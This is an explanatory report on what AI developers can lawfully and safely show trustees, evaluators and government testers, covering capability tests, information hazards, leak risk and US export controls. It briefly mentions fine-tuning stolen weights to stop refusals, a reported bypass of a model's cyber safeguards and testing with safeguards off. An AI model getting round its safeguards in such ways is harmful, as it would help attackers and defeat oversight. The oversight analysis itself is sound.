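# Security and information-hazard limits on what AI developers may show outside overseers

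## Who the outside overseers are and what they might be shown

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Leaked test results or models could help an attacker, so developers keep much of this material inside the company. Outside overseers are the directors, trustees, advisors, private evaluators and government testers who check a developer's conduct but are not its employees. They need to see the evidence to judge whether the developer is acting safely.

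When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, widened outside access in October 2026, it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on its safety work, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to a few outsiders and has them publish their conclusions. How well this works depends on the material and on who reviews it.

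### Weights, capability tests and thresholds

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer program adjusts during training until the model performs well. A customer who uses the model over the internet has no access to the weights. The developer runs the model, and can watch for misuse and close the customer's account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them or end their access. They can also train it a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

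A capability test measures what a model can do. In a biological test, the tester might ask the model to find the mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Or the tester might measure uplift, which is how much further one group of volunteers gets with the model than another gets with only ordinary internet access. In a cyber test, the tester might have the model attack a practice network and record how much of it the model takes over.

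A low score may show only that the safeguards worked, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block harmful exchanges. Testers may therefore ask for a version that does not refuse, with the filters off. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that more time and deeper access make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive). A score alone cannot show whether a poor result reflects a real limit or a refusal, but reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, can help.

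A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that stronger protections become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research. Anthropic would regard it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost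 within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause.

Even so, no test shows by itself whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will settle the question, and it asks for a strong argument rather than a pass mark. Whether a model "significantly" helps a would-be attacker is a judgement, and an outsider who wants to check it has to see more than the conclusion.

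### The overseers and what each decides

A company's board of directors chooses, supervises and can replace its chief executive, and votes on the company's largest decisions. A non-executive director sits on the board without holding a management job at the company. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, is a non-executive director at Anthropic.

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors. Anthropic has given much of that power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it introduced in 2023 as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees: the health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist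 Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when its holder left to take a job at Anthropic.

The trustees have less say over any particular model than their power over the board suggests. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send the board and the Trust the Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the company relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to a risk other developers already create. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

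Others can also bypass the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the Trust as the company's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

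An advisor gives an opinion but has no vote. A developer might consult a biologist or a former security official, and is free to ignore their advice.

Private evaluators work for separate organisations that test models or review a developer's own assessment of them. They decide what to conclude and, within their contracts, what to publish, but not whether a model is released. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Both arrangements depart from recent practice, in which outside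 evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That is too late to catch problems that start while the developer is still training the model or using it in-house.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for their governments, testing models for dangerous abilities and advising on what they find. Even government testers may get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

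### An invented example: five trustees and a file

In this invented case, a developer has trained a model but not yet released it. A five-member trust must judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold by being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Four trustees are US citizens. The fifth is a Canadian citizen who lives in the United States on a work visa and is not a permanent resident. The developer's file on the model contains six items.

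1. **The verdict.** The company has concluded that the model falls short of the threshold.
2. **The scores.** These are the results of each biological and cyber test, with figures for people who attempted the same tasks without the model.
3. **The test method.** This part of the file has the questions, the marking scheme and the techniques that the testers used to draw out the model's full ability.
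4. **The raw transcripts.** These are complete records of what the testers typed and what the model wrote back, including any answers that would be of real use to a weapon-maker.
5. **An unpatched flaw.** During the cyber tests the model found a security hole in widely used software that another company makes. That company has not yet fixed it.
6. **The weights.**

A trustee who sees only the verdict must either accept or distrust it. A trustee who also sees the scores can compare them with the threshold, but needs the method to judge whether the testers tried hard enough or left a safeguard switched on. With the transcripts and a biologist's help, the trustee can also check whether the testers marked a dangerous answer as harmless.

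The items after the transcripts are much less useful to overseers and increasingly dangerous to show. A trustee can learn that the model finds serious software flaws without learning where this one is, and the flaw has little to do with biology anyway. The weights are numbers that no trustee can read. They would be useful to an evaluator who wanted to run new tests, but evaluators can often run these through the developer's own systems without holding a copy.

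Much of this file has real counterparts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers both released and unreleased models, and the company publishes such reports with some passages redacted. When METR reviewed an earlier pilot report, Anthropic supplied unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. As for the flaw, Anthropic (2026) reports that defenders using Claude have found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. An important difference is that the invented trust makes the threshold decision itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees ordinarily receive a decision that management has already made.

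### Forbidden, refusable or unwise

When a company tells a trustee, "We can't show you that," it may mean that the law prohibits the disclosure, that the company has chosen to refuse, or that it thinks the disclosure would be dangerous. People often fail to distinguish these reasons, but an overseer should respond differently to each.

A law can forbid sharing even when the company and the overseer both want it. Whether sharing is legal can also depend on who the overseer is. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the company may be allowed to show some pages to four of the trustees but not to the Canadian trustee. The company cannot waive such a rule, but it can apply for a licence or remove the controlled details from the page.

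A developer may refuse to share information when the law leaves the choice to the company, as it does for much commercial information. For example, a developer may generally choose whether to show a trustee how it trains its models, unless the trustee has a right to see the material. Such rights depend on the overseer's role. Directors have rights under company law. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information under an agreement with the company, which has its own exceptions. An advisor or a private evaluator has whatever rights the developer agreed to.

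Sharing is unwise when the likely harm from a leak outweighs the benefit of the better decision the overseer could make. This is an estimate, and the evidence is mixed. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed, but the attacks show that evaluators are targets. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They nevertheless consider leaks unlikely, and think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file, can probably contain the risk. That argument is more convincing for documents than for model weights, because a single leak of weights is permanent. Withholding information is also risky, since trustees who see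 too little may approve a dangerous model.

Anthropic lists four reasons for redacting parts of a Risk Report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. These mix what a developer is forbidden to show, what it may refuse to show and what it would be unwise to show. Intellectual property mostly falls under what the company may refuse to show, and public safety under what it would be unwise to show. Privacy can be a legal duty or a courtesy. Legal compliance covers export controls and national security restrictions, but also contracts with third parties. A developer that signs a confidentiality agreement creates the obstacle itself, since it could have negotiated an exception for its overseers.

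The same policy lets outside reviewers see more than the public. Reviewers get the Risk Report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. Anthropic adds that it would not withhold material from them merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. Unlike the public, reviewers accept a duty of confidentiality. So a danger that justifies keeping a passage off the internet does not automatically justify keeping it from an outside overseer. A company that cites that danger needs a further reason to think the passage would leak through that overseer under the conditions of access.

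In the invented file, the company might be within its rights to refuse the scores to an advisor, but a trust that has to rule on the threshold could hardly do that without them. Telling the trustees exactly where the software flaw lies might be lawful but would be foolish, since none of them needs to know. Giving a trustee copies of the weights would be reckless, whatever the trustee's nationality. The transcripts are the hard case because they are the best evidence of whether the testers got it right, but they may also contain the instructions the testers were looking for.

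## Information hazard: when a finding is itself dangerous

A test transcript that contains working instructions for a weapon poses an information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

In a "data hazard", the danger lies in specific details. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an "idea hazard", the general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the rest. An "attention hazard" can come from information that is already public. Attackers have many options to choose from, and a report that singles out the most promising one saves them a long search.

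The invented company's file could contain all of these. The transcripts may hold dangerous data. The testers' techniques for drawing out the model's full ability are ideas that might work on other models. If the verdict had been that the model crossed the threshold, thieves would have learned from a leak which model was worth stealing.

Bostrom's list includes the risk that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment, so a company could call almost any secret an information hazard without misusing the term. To decide what an overseer may see, it helps to ask who would be hurt. If a rival copies a training method, the company loses money. If a stranger follows the instructions in a transcript, other people may die. If a test shows that the company was careless, disclosure mainly hurts its reputation, which is a poor reason to hide the test from overseers responsible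 for catching such failures.

A company often has several motives for withholding information. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, cites both misuse and proprietary concerns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* as reasons to keep some training data private. An overseer can ask whether the company would still refuse if danger to the public were the only consideration. Bostrom himself warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

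Hazard alone makes a disclosure unwise, not illegal.

### The argument for withholding

A developer that keeps a finding from its overseers because the finding is dangerous relies on three premises:

1. Someone who got hold of the finding would gain real uplift from it.
2. Showing the finding to the overseers would add materially to the chance of a leak.
3. The overseers can do their job with less.

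Withholding a finding from overseers achieves little or nothing if the finding wouldn't help anyone cause harm, or if sharing it wouldn't make a leak more likely. The case for withholding is less clear when overseers need the full finding to do their job. Withholding might still be right, but the company then has to weigh the danger of a leak against the danger of a badly informed decision.

### How much a thief would gain

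The information a thief gets from a finding can be very different from the help a user gets from the model. Reading that a model scored 60% on a virology test doesn't teach anyone virology. But a transcript records the model's help word for word, and someone who steals the weights has the model itself. The danger of a stolen transcript or stolen weights depends heavily on how much the model actually helps.

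*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

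The volunteers spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the work did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that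 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect may be anywhere from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. They caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

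If a company cites this trial in late 2026 as evidence that its new model is harmless, the argument will be weak for some of the tasks. The 2025 models often gave the volunteers wrong DNA sequences and reagents, the kind of mistake a better model stops making. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Still, a result about one model can be out of date when the next is released. In cyber tests that the security firm Irregular describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Models may not improve as quickly in biology, but a trustee should want evidence about the new model itself.

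The trial also gives a reason to worry about the transcripts. The volunteers struggled to get accurate answers out of the models. A transcript from a capability test could help a novice who stole it overcome that difficulty, because an expert has already asked the right questions and used the best techniques for drawing out answers. If the marks are attached, the novice would also know which answers were correct.

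In the invented file, the verdict gives an attacker almost nothing, and the scores give little more. The test method's marking scheme may be harmless, but its questions may contain hazardous details, and the testers' techniques may work on other models. The transcripts could give an attacker real help if the model answered well. The weights certainly could, and so could the software flaw until the software's maker fixes it.

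The company has concluded that its model can't significantly help people with basic training to make a weapon. That makes it harder to justify withholding the transcripts from five trustees on the grounds that the model's answers are too dangerous to read. The testers' questions could still be hazardous themselves, or the answers might help a trained virologist but not a novice. If so, the company owes the trustees that explanation. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim.

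### How much the overseers add to the risk of a leak

Suppose that ten employees hold a finding and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. If the company also shows the finding to five overseers who are just as reliable, the chance rises to 7.2%. But if 300 employees already hold the finding, the chance of a leak is already 77.8%, and adding the five overseers raises it only to 78.3%.

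More generally, if *n* people hold a finding and each has a chance *p* of leaking it, then *k* more people add

(1 − *p*)^*n* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]

to the chance of a leak. The first part is the chance that the finding would otherwise have stayed secret, and the second is the chance that at least one newcomer leaks it. Newcomers matter less as the original group grows, because the secret was less likely to survive anyway.

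These numbers are illustrative, and the 0.5% is invented. But a company can count the people who have access to a file, and an overseer can ask for the count. If hundreds of employees can open it, the company can hardly argue that five more readers would make the difference. The company should also treat the 77.8% as a reason to give fewer employees access, and the overseers would then add more to the risk.

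The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which people become targets because of what they know. Trustees and directors are easy to identify because companies publish their names. If each of the five overseers had a 5% chance of leaking the finding, adding them to the group of ten would raise the risk from 4.9% to 26.4%. In that case, the company might do better to improve the overseers' security than to argue about their number.

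Independence is the weaker assumption, because many leaks come from computer systems rather than individual decisions. If all fifteen people read the file on one well-guarded server, a single break-in exposes it regardless of how many have read it, so the overseers add little risk. If the company emails copies to the overseers, it creates several new places to attack. The theft of METR's access key shows that attackers look at evaluators' systems. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, described recent security changes to its evaluations of frontier models and the work that remained.

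The arithmetic also weights every leak equally, but an overseer who talks carelessly about a transcript does less harm than one who loses a copy. Inspection in a secure reading room directly addresses the worry about leaks because overseers leave with only what they can remember.

Sharing the verdict and the scores adds little risk of a leak, since many employees probably know them already. Sharing the transcripts adds more if the company has confined them to a small biosecurity team. Very few people should know about the flaw, so each additional person who learns of it matters. Giving a trustee a copy of the weights would carry the greatest risk, because the copy would sit outside the systems that the company built to guard them.

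### Whether the overseers can do with less

Several organisations and researchers have tried to sort evaluation results by how widely evaluators should share them. The Frontier Model Forum did so for biological tests, drawing on discussions among its member companies. The Canadian government's guidance (ISED Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*) covers evaluations in general, and it presumes transparency but asks evaluators to withhold selected details. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) grades the information that those two countries' AI safety institutes might pass to institutes elsewhere.

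| | Share most freely | Share with more care | Hold most closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | For the public: research question, outline of methods, main findings, limitations | For trusted networks: full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis | For those responsible for safeguards: specific model vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |
| ISED Canada | For the public: purpose, methods, model version, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | For trusted actors: more sensitive material, under controls | For the developer or system owner: detailed findings, including vulnerabilities |
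| Thurnherr | "No Brainers": evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | "Gray Area": detailed methods, risk forecasts, results shared after a model's release | "High Trust": results shared before release, access to unreleased models, weights |

All of these schemes allow a finding's category to change. The Forum marks many of its entries as dependent on the result, so a finding that would normally be public may become private if it reveals a way to exploit the model. It also suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely after a fix, or after a set time such as 12 months.

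The schemes give a company little basis for treating its trustees like the general public. ISED Canada names independent oversight bodies among the trusted actors who may receive more sensitive material. The Forum's list of trusted networks includes government agencies, researchers, other developers and key vendors, but doesn't mention directors or trustees. For the most closely held material, though, the Forum asks whether the information is relevant to a decision the recipient has to make. A trust that must rule on a danger threshold easily passes that test, while an advisor the company hired to comment on something else does not.

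Thurnherr puts test results in the most restricted category while a model is unreleased and in the "Gray Area" afterwards. That makes sense for a foreign institute, which can usually wait, but the invented trustees have to decide before release, when the results are most sensitive. Some of Thurnherr's reasons for caution, protecting companies from competitors and keeping their goodwill, have little to do with whether a finding could help someone build a weapon.

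An evaluator who withholds the dangerous part of a finding can often supply something in its place. ISED Canada suggests explaining how the testers made and checked a hazardous set of questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples. It also wants evaluators to report uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on a similar set, so it could fall on either side of an 85% threshold. Another reason it gives for secrecy is that later models may be trained on published questions. Sharing the questions with a trustee who keeps them confidential avoids this problem.

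The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much an evaluator can disclose about a serious result without giving readers the means to repeat it. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off and no human help, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's scale.

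An attacker who reads the summary learns that the models can do this and roughly what it costs, but does not get the tools the models built or the versions without safeguards. The announcement may still create an attention hazard, but defenders needed the warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

A summary like this might be enough for a trustee to conclude that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, but the details of the test also matter. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was responding to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Readers know about the error because the institute found and disclosed it. If a developer's own testers had missed such an error or left it out, a trustee could not have discovered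 it from the scores alone, and someone would have had to read the logs.

Bostrom observes that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the remedy may be to provide more. A low score from a test run with a safeguard left on is one example. If the model is far from the threshold, the invented trustees may need only the verdict, the scores with their margin of error, and an account of the method and its weaknesses. If it is close, they also need the transcripts, or a report from a biologist they trust who has read them. They don't need the flaw's location or the weights in either case.

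### The case for sharing more

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks people worry too much about revealing what models can do. In 2023 he wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR. He wanted the team to be more willing to publish its tasks, results and detailed observations of what AI agents did well and badly.

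Christiano argues that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that even careful developers might wrongly assume, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. Clear evidence of dangerous abilities also makes governments more likely to act. The main downside he considers is that such evidence attracts investment and speeds up AI development. He expects this effect to be fairly small, partly because the people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do, and partly because faster investment now uses up easy improvements and so slows progress later. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

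That ratio isn't enough to decide what to do with the transcripts. Christiano is mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and the harm he estimates is faster progress, not a stranger obtaining a laboratory procedure. Thurnherr describes some of the risks this estimate leaves out. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, leaked results can point malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have tried, and the methods testers use to draw out dangerous abilities can work equally well for an attacker. These are strong reasons not to publish detailed biological findings.

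These are weaker reasons to keep the findings from overseers. Christiano notes that information about capabilities helps people outside the field most, because those who work with the models every day already have a good sense of what they can do. Trustees are often outsiders, and those in the invented example have to decide whether the model is dangerous. The company could give them much of this benefit by showing the evidence to five people, without publishing any of it.

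## Export controls: when showing a foreign overseer counts as an export

A company that wants to show its trustees a file may need the government's permission if one of them is a foreign citizen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also serve a foreign military or a weapons programme. The regulations apply even when nothing is shipped. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Canadian visitor, the law treats the conversation as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export.

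Violations carry civil and criminal penalties, so a cautious lawyer may advise against any disclosure of doubtful legality. Much of what an overseer wants to see needs no licence, but the company has to work through the regulations to be sure.

### How the regulations decide

The deemed-export rule, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), applies to "technology" and source code but not to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. "Technology" here means only information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a particular item. A procedure for growing a dangerous virus could qualify. The percentage of virology questions that a model answered correctly almost certainly doesn't, because nobody needs that figure to develop, produce or use anything.

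BIS also publishes the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. The list includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the technology for producing some of them. Information that matches no entry usually falls into a catch-all category, and exporters can send it to most countries without a licence. A company that cites export controls to an overseer should therefore be able to name the entry it has in mind.

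The company must then ask whether it would be releasing the technology. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone passes the technology on to a foreign person in speech or writing. A foreign trustee who reads a controlled procedure on a locked-down screen in a secure reading room has therefore received an export, even if they leave without a copy.

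The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the events of June 2026, notes that under a 2016 BIS rule, neither a brief look at an item nor potential access to it is necessarily a release. A trustee who walks past the computers that hold a model's weights learns nothing about the weights. A trustee whose account could open a controlled file, but who never opens it, is probably in the same position, so the company has a legal reason to record who opens which files.

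Whether the deemed-export rule applies also depends on the recipient's immigration status. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as certain refugees, are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page, but people on work visas are not. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. If the Canadian trustee in the invented case received a green card, the rule would no longer apply, even though the trustee would be just as likely to leak the file as before.

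These exemptions apply to people inside the United States. Sending or taking an item out of the country is an ordinary export, regardless of the recipient's nationality. If one of the four American trustees carried a controlled transcript to a meeting in London, that trustee could need a licence unless an exception applied.

Finally, the company checks whether the export needs a licence, which depends on why BIS controls the item and which country it is going to. BIS treats Canada more leniently than almost any other country, but some chemical and biological technology can need a licence even for Canada. An item outside the list can also need one if the exporter knows that someone will use it for a prohibited purpose, such as a biological weapon. BIS can also inform an individual company, through an "is-informed" letter, that specified exports now require a licence. If a licence is required,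 the company can look for a standing exception in the regulations or apply for a licence.

### Published information and software flaws

The regulations don't cover "published" information, which is information already available to the public without restrictions on its further spread (section 734.7). They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A developer's confidential capability tests would be unlikely to qualify for either exclusion.

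Because the export rules exclude published information, a company could need a licence to show an unpublished procedure to one Canadian under a duty of confidentiality, but not to discuss the same procedure with that person once it was on a public website. Confidentiality makes a leak less likely, but it also keeps the information unpublished and therefore subject to the rules. The company should not publish a dangerous procedure to escape a licence requirement, but it can check how much of a transcript repeats textbooks and journal articles, since the exclusion already covers that part.

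The regulations have separate rules for software flaws. They define "intrusion software", roughly, as software designed to get past a computer's defences and then take data or change how the machine runs. As Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains, BIS controls the tools for generating, delivering and directing intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

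Security researchers need to exchange such technology to get flaws fixed, so the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure". The definition, which HSF Kramer (2021) quotes, requires the other party to be "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". In the invented case, the company that makes the flawed software meets that test, but a trustee who wants to know how dangerous the model is does not. Most evaluators would not meet it either.

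They can probably use a broader exception. The current regulation, *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, authorises most deemed exports of controlled cybersecurity items without requiring the recipient to help with repairs. It excludes nationals of a few embargoed countries and people acting for certain foreign governments. It also excludes cases where the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to attack a system without its owner's permission. None of these exclusions covers the Canadian trustee. So the company could lawfully show the trustee the report on the flaw even if it contains controlled technology, which a plain description of a bug may not.

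### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule added an entry specifically for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. It covered the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

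BIS based the control on the amount of computation because it rises with performance and is easier to measure in advance than danger. The entry excluded weights that a developer had already published. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best published one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them.

Exporting covered weights to any destination required a licence. BIS would presume approval for applications involving 18 allied countries and territories, including Canada and the United Kingdom, and it created a licence exception for companies there that met security conditions.

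For deemed exports, BIS waived the licence requirement for people "employed by" organisations with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States or one of those places. A developer could therefore let its own foreign engineers work with the weights. The waiver did not mention trustees, directors or advisors, but it also didn't require the employer to be the developer. Read literally, it would have covered a Canadian trustee employed by an American university. A retired Canadian trustee would have needed a licence, which BIS would have been inclined to grant.

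The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but nobody had to comply before May 15. On May 13, Commerce announced that it had begun to rescind the rule, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

Writers have since disagreed about 4E091's formal status. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the rule rescinded and cites Commerce's press release. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes it as "currently not enforced", and the law firm Mayer Brown also refers to a policy of non-enforcement. "Not enforced" is the safer description, because announcing a repeal in a press release doesn't change the text of a regulation. As of mid-2026, 4E091 was best understood as a dormant rule. A developer that gave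 weights to a foreign overseer faced little risk of punishment under it, but the government could resume enforcement more easily than it could write a new rule.

Even if fully enforced, 4E091 would have had little effect on the material overseers most often ask for, because it covered model weights, not test scores or transcripts. BIS also wrote that it was placing no new restrictions on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

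### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter restricting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a recently released version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks, and officials had heard of a way around those safeguards. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

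Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

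The letter was much broader than its second ground, covering Canadians and Britons as well as Russian intelligence officers. Commerce has often sent is-informed letters about chip exports to China, but those letters concern specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

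Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models for all users that night, including Americans, because it could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest. Its foreign employees also lost access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

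After the two sides negotiated, Lutnick wrote again on June 26 and dropped the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption, which covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

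Four days later Commerce withdrew the whole requirement. Lutnick wrote to the Anthropic executive Tom Brown on June 30 that neither model needed a licence any longer, and he expressly included deemed exports. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. On July 1, Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

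### Whether using a model is an export

The directive's weakest point was its premise that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

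Fable seemed to fit them well, since its users received answers but never the weights. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted BIS already had that power. BIS had treated API access as separate from the export of weights when it wrote the diffusion rule.

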